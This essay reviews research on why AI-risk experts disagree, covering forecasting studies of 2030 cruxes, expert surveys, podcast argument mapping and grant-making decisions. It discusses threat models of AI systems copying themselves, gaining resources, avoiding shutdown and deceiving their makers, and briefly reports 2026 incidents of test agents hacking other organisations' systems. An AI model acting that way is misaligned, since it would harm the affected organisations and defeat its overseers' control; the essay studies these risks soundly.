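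The sceptics did miss one argument, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that this argument came first on the concerned group's list but was absent from the sceptics' version. Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's premises, and the argument can change an estimate a great deal. The sceptics may therefore have understood most of the other side's individual points without seeing why those points added up to such a high probability.

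Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though three concerned participants and one sceptic were not. Some complained that the other side misunderstood them. Summarising an argument is also a fairly easy test to pass, since a student can summarise a philosopher's proof without seeing why it is persuasive.

### What each side wanted to know by 2030

The second hypothesis was that the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, their forecasts should have converged once they assumed that a particular event had happened. For most of the questions, the forecasts didn't converge.

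The table shows medians for selected questions. "Worth" is the value of information as a share of the maximum, so a question worth 100% would settle whether the catastrophe will happen. Without any of these events, the medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: worth | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 6% | 2.43% | 0.1% | 0% |
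| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 2.04% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 1.51% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 28% | 0.43% | 1% | 1.15% |
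| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% | 0% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 21% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The best question for each group was whether people who currently agreed with them would change their minds. If researchers you trust became much less worried, they would probably have seen evidence that would convince you too, so this needn't mean that either group follows the crowd. The concerned group would also learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers did. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their arguments didn't convince him now, their changing sides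 might not either.

Apart from that, the groups' top questions hardly overlapped. The concerned group cared most about alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%. Such a solution would remove most of the concerned group's worry, reducing its median to 2%, but would not change the sceptics' median.

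Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. For the median person in both groups, six questions had no value as cruxes. These included questions about economic growth and compulsory testing, whether AI could write successful apps and academic review articles by itself, and whether it would divide Republicans from Democrats. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the American economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI.

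A question can be worth nothing even when its topic is important, though. The other two of the six were about whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Both groups considered this important, but one participant thought the criteria would be too easy to meet, and another found them too vague to forecast. The figures are also medians, so a question worth nothing to the median participant might be worth a lot to someone else in the group. For at least half of the participants in each group, their own best question was worth more than 5% of the maximum. Some of that is probably luck, because the highest of more than thirty rough scores tends to be an overestimate.

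Participants made these forecasts quickly and might have answered differently with more time. They answered two slightly different versions of a question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median concerned participant put the chance at 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one.

The most valuable question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, a much later deadline. It was worth 8.93% of their maximum. Their median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean: ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. Economists argue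 about whether AI will cause explosive growth, but settling that wouldn't settle what the growth would mean for AI risk.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

One question stood out as likely to bring the two sides closer together. It asks whether, by 31 December 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, formerly called ARC Evals) or a similar project will conclude that the most advanced AI models can do all of the following:

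- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help,
- acquire resources effectively,
- successfully avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild".

Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, one of the two versions of this question was expected to reduce the disagreement more than any other question with a 2030 deadline. The runner-up, about AI writing and releasing better AI software without being asked, came first for seven pairs.

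Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of two participants they call Yael and Blake, whose expected convergence was the median of all pairs.

| | Yael, concerned | Blake, sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe today | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Credence that evaluators report the finding | 31.5% | 15% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

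Yael and Blake are 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators report the finding, the gap widens to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes a good deal more worried and Blake barely reacts. If they don't, it narrows to 19.2. The compromise between Yael's and Blake's credences, calculated as for Ingrid and Felix, is 22.2%:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The two groups can therefore expect the answer to close the gap by about one percentage point, or between 4% and 5% of it. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, or 1.2 points. The 5.35% comes from their value of discrimination, which doesn't measure disagreement in percentage points. They seem to have calculated the 1.2 by applying that percentage to the 22.7-point gap.

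The expected gap again depends on whose credence you use. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, much as Ingrid's gap did. Most of the expected convergence comes from Yael becoming less worried as years pass without the finding, rather than from the two meeting in the middle.

Blake's reaction is unusually small. The median sceptic would raise their probability from 0.1% to 1% if the finding came true, but they think there is only a 1% chance of that. Many sceptics had said that demonstrations would persuade them where theory hadn't, so this is the sort of evidence they asked for.

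The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some said it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time, or would expect governments to respond. This is partly why their median forecast would stay at 25% after the finding and fall only to 22.8% without it.

The question works much better as a crux for some other pairs. Riley, a concerned participant, gave the finding a 55% chance and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 30% to 35% if it happened. Flint, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and would go from 1.1% to 1.3%. By the institute's measure, learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. Riley and Flint wouldn't change their forecasts much more than Yael and Blake would, but they disagree far more about whether the finding will happen.

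A very informative question can also widen a disagreement. The concerned group's favourite question was whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates, and answering it would widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%. In that pair, Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried, but rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Neither expects the researchers to change their minds, so the gap is more likely to widen than narrow.

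The 5% figure is for one question considered alone. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would think if several of the events happened together, or if none did, so the study doesn't show how far apart they would be after learning everything there is to learn by 2030. The researchers also accept that better questions may exist and invited readers to suggest some.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

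The study found much more evidence for the third hypothesis, that the groups disagreed about the more distant future. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
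| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. These figures are close, although the two groups had seemed to disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

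Part of the change comes from counting a wider set of outcomes. The sceptics gave these outcomes a 7.6% chance of happening before 2100, about 60 times their figure for existential catastrophe. They even gave a higher probability than the concerned group did, 4% compared with 2%, that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being this century. Many of the sceptics described themselves as concerned about the risks from advanced AI, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

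The rest comes from lengthening the period. The concerned group expects the matter to be settled by 2100, for better or worse, while the sceptics think most of the danger lies after that. This is still a large disagreement for anyone deciding how urgently to act. Only a government that believed the sceptics' estimates could reasonably spend decades studying the problem.

The groups agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that they wouldn't necessarily regard such a displacement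 as bad.

The sceptics gave several reasons why AI could be better than us at nearly everything by 2100 and still take another 350 years to become the main force in the world. The few tasks left to people might be important, as with self-driving cars, which have been almost ready for a long time. Machines might think well long before they can handle physical objects well, and they would need to do both to gain much power. People might also build powerful AI and then decide not to use it widely, because of the cost or the danger. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

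The other big disagreement is about what goals AI systems will have. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Their estimates for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics argued that an AI could have many different goals, most of which don't require killing everyone. The concerned participants replied that almost any goal is easier to reach with the resources people are using, and that people might get in the way.

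These sceptics already expect powerful AI, so arguing that it is coming would not alarm them. They disagree with the concerned experts about what happens after it arrives.

### Which claim is the extraordinary one

The fourth hypothesis was that the two groups disagreed about something more basic than AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years, so the sceptics found it extraordinary to say that a new technology would end it within decades. The concerned participants found it extraordinary to expect humans to survive alongside something more intelligent. They pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

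One concerned participant noticed that the sceptics mostly listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group mostly listed what must go right for humanity to survive. The participant called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Carlsmith and Soares had differed in the same way.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Blake thought "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. The concerned participants were more willing to follow a multi-step argument without seeing each step demonstrated, because they thought waiting for demonstrations could be fatal.

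It is less clear that these are general differences in outlook. A commenter on the institute's summary asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, in which case it might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts that the future will differ from the past needs a long argument to explain why, whereas someone who expects things to continue can point to history. The institute proposes testing this by checking whether people with the same preferences also take the same side on other subjects. Until somebody does, "worldview" is partly a name for whatever the other three hypotheses left unexplained.

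### Why so few minds changed

The simplest explanation is that the arguments weren't good enough. One commenter thought this counted mainly against the concerned group. They reasoned that long, complicated arguments about the future often fail, and that one which can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. They added that superforecasters have little to lose by becoming more worried, while people who work on AI safety may have built their careers and sense of purpose on the danger being real.

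The superforecasters earned their record on questions covering much shorter periods. In one large comparison with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. No one knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. The sceptics' arguments had little effect, given that half of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because of the news.

Recruitment explains some of the result. The institute looked for people below 1% and people above 10%, leaving out everyone in between, who might have been the easiest to move. The sceptics had also just been through a tournament designed to persuade them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion there hadn't materially moved either side. It isn't surprising that people whom the arguments had already failed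 to convince remained unconvinced. The institute chose the concerned experts partly because others had recommended them as able to present their view clearly, and good advocates may be hard to convert.

Small changes of mind are common in this kind of work. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The responses cover only successful cases, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Those researchers usually had an experiment to run together, whereas the AI participants could only make forecasts, so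 no result arrived during the eight weeks that could count against either side.

Selection probably explains much of the gap's size and some of its persistence. Different starting assumptions better explain why the two groups would look for different evidence, and why one of them could be unmoved by a solution to alignment. To separate the two explanations properly, the institute would have to repeat the study with people across the whole range of estimates, including some at 3% or 5%, and see whether their estimates changed.

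### Which side had forecast AI progress better

Most of the study's questions will have answers by the end of 2030, when the two groups' accuracy can be compared. The 2022 tournament allows an earlier check on similar groups. Its superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected 2030. It happened in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

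According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that occurred. This is a bad miss, but it may reflect fewer separate mistakes than it seems, because someone who is too cautious about AI progress in general will be wrong about several benchmarks at once.

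The institute's review found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The check therefore gives little reason to conclude that the sceptics are also wrong about the long-term risk, or to trust either side's long-term figures more than the other's.

Even if the sceptics had foreseen faster progress, it might not have changed their minds. In the 2023 study, they gave a 70% chance that AI would reach a programming milestone by 2030, slightly higher than the concerned group's 65%. Their median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not AI reached the milestone. Better evidence against their position would be that AI systems have since started to do the things the sceptics said would worry them.

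### Where the 2030 cruxes stand in October 2026

The strongest crux is still unresolved. As of early October 2026, no evaluator appears to have published a conclusion on all three abilities in the question. The answer could become "yes" at any time but can't be "no" until the end of 2030.

The absence of a finding so far is weak evidence in itself. Suppose someone gave it a 25% chance in May 2023 and thought it equally likely to come in any month. About 41 of the 91 months have now passed, so the chance of a finding in the remaining 50 would be

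1 − 0.75^(50/91) ≈ 15%

If nothing else relevant had happened, this person should now be somewhat less worried. But in 2026, leading AI companies reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and some training was paused as a result. Anyone who thought such behaviour was decades away has good reason to reconsider.

These incidents don't settle the question. Breaking into a computer may help an AI system gain resources, but the evaluators would also have to conclude that the system could copy itself effectively and keep running while people tried to switch it off. The sceptics gave their 1% for the complete finding, so it would be a mistake to report it as what they must now believe. One of them warned in 2023 that models might only barely meet the criteria, and that he wouldn't find this very alarming.

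Several of the other cruxes can't be settled yet because of how the organisers worded them. Two depend on what superforecasters will say in 2030. The question about economic growth depends on the average over the whole period, and the one about war requires an officially declared war that lasts at least a year. The one about compulsory testing in the United States requires a government regulation, so voluntary promises by companies don't count.

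The hardest question to resolve may be whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows "power-seeking behavior". Qualifying behaviour includes hacking without human direction, which this year's incidents seem to fit. It is less clear that stopping a training run or pausing a model's use counts as trying to disable it, so someone would have to rule on that. If the answer were "yes", the participants' 2023 forecasts suggest a median risk of 30% for the concerned group and 0.2% for the sceptics.

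## Mapping the positions of many people

Only 22 people took part in the 2023 joint study, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed, so the beliefs that divide them may not be the ones that divide AI researchers in general. Surveys such as AI Impacts' reach thousands of researchers, but a respondent's probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

A map of many people's positions should show which beliefs go together and how common each one is. Researchers have tried to make one by asking people whether they agree with each reason on a list, by collecting reasons from people's public statements, and by diagramming the arguments themselves.

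### Asking experts for their reasons

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied.

The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, Field had a language model pick out the main objections and counterarguments from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The table shows six of the statements, with the average rating in each profession.

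| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
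| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who thought that future AI would be a tool without goals tended to think that we could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this outlook seeing AI as a controllable tool, and people who held it tended to want AGI soon. Others saw AI as what Field calls an uncontrollable agent. They tended to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, to think that researchers should be concerned, and to want more caution.

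The two clusters are groups of statements whose answers correlate. Field describes them as distinct worldviews, but didn't sort the respondents into camps. Many respondents must hold a mixture, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, which means at least 20% agreed with both. Those answers are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve a specialist's attention. The three professions also gave similar average answers about self-preservation, one of the beliefs that is supposed to separate the two worldviews.

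Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical ideas, four of them from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The study's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The less people knew about it, the more they tended to think the risks were overstated. Another was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

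Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research, and that anyone explaining the risks should start with the basic concepts.

### Whether ignorance causes low concern

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is fairly weak, at −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

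Safety researchers account for part of the link. Most of those in the sample came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and as a group they knew the terms and were worried. Their averages are all exact sevenths (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so they probably come from seven people. If so, none of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average for that statement was 1.29. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, which is still well below 41%.

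Learning about AI safety might make people worried. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it, and some take jobs in the field. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading a short passage changed respondents' views. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay mostly about the dangers of other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the data couldn't show that the passages had caused the rise. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment also tested the effect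 of five minutes of reading, which is very different from knowing a subject.

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 heard the case at greater length. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 people who filled in the same questionnaire before and after the event. The median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

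| How much people had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, so it wasn't an experiment. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt they ought to give a higher number, and the second questionnaire came too soon to show whether the change lasted. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the rise is exaggerated. The experts' downward shift comes from two people.

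Newcomers weren't less worried than other attendees before the event, when familiarity and risk estimates were not significantly correlated. They still moved the most, as we'd expect if they had been less worried only because they hadn't heard the arguments. Afterwards, the least familiar people gave the highest estimates, a significant correlation in the opposite direction from Field's. These newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were probably more worried to begin with than most people who know little about AI.

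Hearing one side's case probably raises some newcomers' estimates, at least briefly. But ignorance can't explain the views of the sceptics in the 2023 joint study, who could list most of the other side's best arguments and still weren't persuaded. To find out how much of AI researchers' scepticism comes from ignorance, someone would have to randomly assign some of them to a proper course on AI safety, with critics among the teachers, and question everyone again months later.

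### Extracting reasons from what people have said

A questionnaire can only measure support for the reasons it lists. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) instead uses 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests typically talk for two or three hours.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarised what each guest said about AI and its effects. GPT-4.1 merged the summaries, and the first two models then broke them into conclusions and the premises supporting them. GPT-4.1 compared the results and produced a final version. Each premise received one of five labels:

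- factual, if it claims that something is or was the case,
- forecast, if it claims that something will happen,
- causal, if it claims that one thing leads to another,
- definitional, if it claims what a term means,
- moral, if it claims that something is good or bad.

The models also added premises that a guest had left unsaid but that the argument needed.

The models found 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments about extinction. They compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. In each of these, they looked for the root, the earliest conflict that doesn't depend on another one.

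One pair is LeCun, who finds extinction scenarios implausible, and Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can adequately control the risk. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that safety will improve step by step, as it did with jet engines. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can test for every dangerous behaviour, that a superintelligent system could deceive its makers, and that a single failure could be fatal. The models traced all of this to one conflict, in which LeCun thinks people can control AI's behaviour through design and Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

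The next table compares how often each kind of premise was the root with how often that would be expected from its share of all premises.

| Kind of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

Truong and colleagues used the models to reduce the causal conflicts to 63 questions, which they grouped by hand into 12 themes. They saw the same opposition in every theme, and they call it design against emergence. On the design view, AI is an artefact, so the danger comes from misuse or poor engineering, and people can deal with it like other engineering problems. On the emergence view, advanced AI develops properties that its makers can't foresee, and it may escape their control however careful they are. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents,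 even though Field used a different method and mostly questioned people who aren't famous.

Evidence could settle some of these questions but not others. Truong and colleagues think experiments or simulations could directly address what regulation would achieve. Research could narrow the disagreement about whether safeguards will work, though probably not end it. They think evidence can do little about whether danger is inherent in advanced AI, because people's answers are starting assumptions. That may be too pessimistic, since someone who expects an AI to do only what its designers intended could still be surprised by one that didn't.

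### How far to trust the sorting

Truong and colleagues judged the reliability of the sorting by how often the three models agreed. All three agreed on the root in 69% of the disagreeing pairs. But GPT-4.1 was given the other two models' answers before it answered, so its answers weren't independent. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues checked some doubtful cases by hand, but they don't report comparing the models' sorting with people's on a sample of the arguments.

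They cite an earlier study in which language models read short descriptions of conflicts and identified the causes nearly as well as people did. Those models attributed conflicts to differences in causal beliefs too often. If the newer models do the same, that could help explain why such differences were the most common root found.

The labels also depend on phrasing. The models classed LeCun's disagreement with Yampolskiy as factual, though it is a very clear case of design versus emergence. If LeCun's premise had been worded "good design makes AI controllable", it would have fitted the definition of a causal premise.

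The near absence of moral disagreement may also be partly an artefact, because guests left more than 90% of the moral premises unsaid and the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, these included "Humanity being destroyed is bad", which hardly anyone disputes. Two guests might disagree strongly about whether a cure for ageing is worth a 5% risk of extinction, but if neither mentioned it on the podcast, the models would probably give them both the same uncontroversial premise.

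The 1,072 disagreements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only 69 arguments. One optimist's argument can appear in 43 pairs, so a single guest with an unusual starting point could noticeably change the percentages. The statistical test Truong and colleagues used treats the pairs as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Drawing the arguments as a diagram

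An argument diagram shows everyone's claims in one picture, with arrows showing which claims bear on which others. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model that builds on their diagram and draws on a literature review and discussions with experts. The project covers the routes by which very capable AI might arrive, how suddenly it might improve, how trained systems might acquire unintended goals, and how much different kinds of safety research would help. Its members planned to map the claims first and then ask experts to assign probabilities to them.

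An invented example, far smaller than either of these diagrams, shows how a path leads from a premise to a conclusion:

AI improves suddenly → nobody gets a warning in time → dangerous systems stay in use → catastrophe

The first claim also starts a second path:

AI improves suddenly → one company gets far ahead → no rival can contain its systems → catastrophe

Suppose Omar gives a 30% chance that AI improves suddenly. If it does, he thinks there is a 90% chance of no warning and a 70% chance that one company gets far ahead. If it improves gradually, he puts these at 40% and 20%. Assuming that the two dangers are otherwise independent, his probability that both occur is

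0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 25%

If he became 80% sure that AI would improve suddenly, it would rise to

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 52%

Omar changed one belief, and the change affected both paths. A list of premises like Carlsmith's doesn't include the speed of progress as a separate premise, so a reader can't see how many of the other credences depend on it. If a hundred people filled in the same diagram, we could also see where they disagree. Some might accept all of Omar's conditional probabilities but doubt that AI will improve suddenly.

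This works only if they accept the diagram. Engineers use a similar diagram, called a fault tree, for nuclear power stations. It starts with an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, notes that people dispute the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios as well as the numbers to put into them. Someone might tell Omar that sudden progress would frighten governments into acting, in which case the diagram would need a new arrow leading away from catastrophe. Another person might reject the distinction between sudden and gradual progress, and would have nothing sensible to enter in the first box.

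Large diagrams also take a lot of work to fill in. A claim that depends on two others needs four conditional probabilities, one for each combination of true and false, and a claim that depends on five needs 32. Until people supply their numbers, the diagram shows which positions someone could hold, but not how many people hold each one.

### Problems that all the maps share

Researchers who map people's positions choose the categories, which may leave out some people's main concerns. When Field let respondents write freely about misconceptions, one wrote that the most pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. Another worried about slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. None of the nine statements mentions either danger, so the clusters don't reflect these people's main concerns. Truong and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the models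 add new topics as they read, but the researchers chose the five kinds of premise beforehand.

People can also respond to a statement in the same way while holding different beliefs. The statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a date with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 but wants to prepare now would disagree with it, and so would someone who expects AGI next year. Two people might also agree that "we can always turn AI off", one because they think machines will stay fairly stupid and the other because they trust the people running them. News of a much cleverer machine might alarm the first person but not the second.

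What people say in public may differ from what they think. Podcast guests may have a company to protect or a book to sell, and Truong and colleagues assume only that guests try to be coherent, not that they are sincere. Technology executives were less likely than academics to sound pessimistic, though the difference was small and could be due to chance. We can't tell from the transcripts whether those executives are calmer or just more careful about what they say. Anonymous surveys like Field's avoid some of this pressure, so it would be useful to give the podcast guests an anonymous questionnaire and compare their answers with the transcripts.

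Maps also go out of date. Field's statements came from interviews begun in 2022, and the MTAIR report appeared in June of that year, before ChatGPT was released. The podcasts run from 2018 to April 2025, so some pairs could match an optimist from the early years with a pessimist who had seen much better AI, and the two might have agreed if they had spoken at the same time.

### Asking the same people again

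If different people answer a new survey, nobody can tell whether opinions have changed since the last one or only the respondents have. For example, some of the rise in the AI Impacts median could come from a change in who replied. A panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. The Harvard survey was in effect a very short panel, and matching each person's two answers showed that six people had become less worried while the median rose.

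Panels can also mislead, because members drop out. If those who find the subject silly leave first, the panel will seem to grow more worried even if nobody changes their mind.

Panelists also need to give their reasons. Suppose the median probability in a panel of 100 people is 10% in both 2026 and 2027. In 2026 most panelists worry that AI will escape human control, but in 2027 most worry that terrorists will use it to make weapons. The headline probability hasn't changed, but most of the old cruxes are now useless.

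Researchers could ask each member of a panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's which event would most change their forecast, and by how much. If that event happened, the next round of forecasts would show whether the member had been right about their own crux.

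## Using cruxes to decide what to fund

A funder needs to find questions whose answers would change which grants they make. A forecaster's test, whether an answer would change a probability, is not enough for this, because a probability can change a lot without changing any grant.

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. Programme X develops ways to contain AI systems that nobody has managed to align, and programme Y trains officials to handle all kinds of AI accidents. The foundation estimates a 40% chance that alignment will be hard, and it scores each programme's expected benefit in arbitrary units.

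| | Programme X | Programme Y |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard (40%) | 10 | 4 |
| Alignment isn't hard (60%) | 1 | 4 |
| Expected value | 4.6 | 4 |

X wins, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. If the foundation could learn the answer before choosing, it would pay for X if alignment was hard and Y if it wasn't:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

Learning the answer is therefore worth up to 6.4 − 4.6 = 1.8 units. All of this gain comes from cases where the foundation would otherwise have chosen X and received 1 unit instead of 4.

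X stays ahead as long as the chance that alignment is hard is above one third. Suppose a second question has a 10% chance of an alarming answer, which would raise the foundation's estimate of that chance from 40% to 80%. A reassuring answer would lower it to about 36%. If a catastrophe can only happen when alignment is hard, the alarming answer would also double the estimated risk. The foundation would still choose X after either answer, so the question has no value for this choice, though a forecaster might find it fascinating.

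The same goes for disagreements: trustees at 40% and 90% should both vote for X, while one at 30% should vote for Y.

Research seldom gives a certain answer. If a study had an 80% chance of giving the right answer, whichever answer was true, acting on it would bring an expected 5.56 units. The study is worth 0.96 units, a little over half the value of certainty. But if both programmes would lose a fifth of their value while the foundation waited for the study, the 5.56 would shrink to about 4.4, and the foundation should fund X today. Cari Tuna, who set up the foundation Good Ventures with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, gave a real example of such a delay in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. She said that "uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction" and that she regrets not acting sooner on lead poisoning, which irreversibly harms children's brains.

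### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker that depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its beliefs about AI and offered to pay people for changing them. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, thought it quite possible that the fund was wrong to focus on AI, or wasn't focusing on it enough. Better answers, he wrote, would change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Beckstead listed these credences and the changes that would earn a prize:

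| Claim | Credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

The credences were Beckstead's own, and he described them as betting odds he would consider fair. He used "AGI" to mean roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Smaller prizes were available for work that clarified a question without changing his credences, including $200,000 for a new standard reference or a standard critique.

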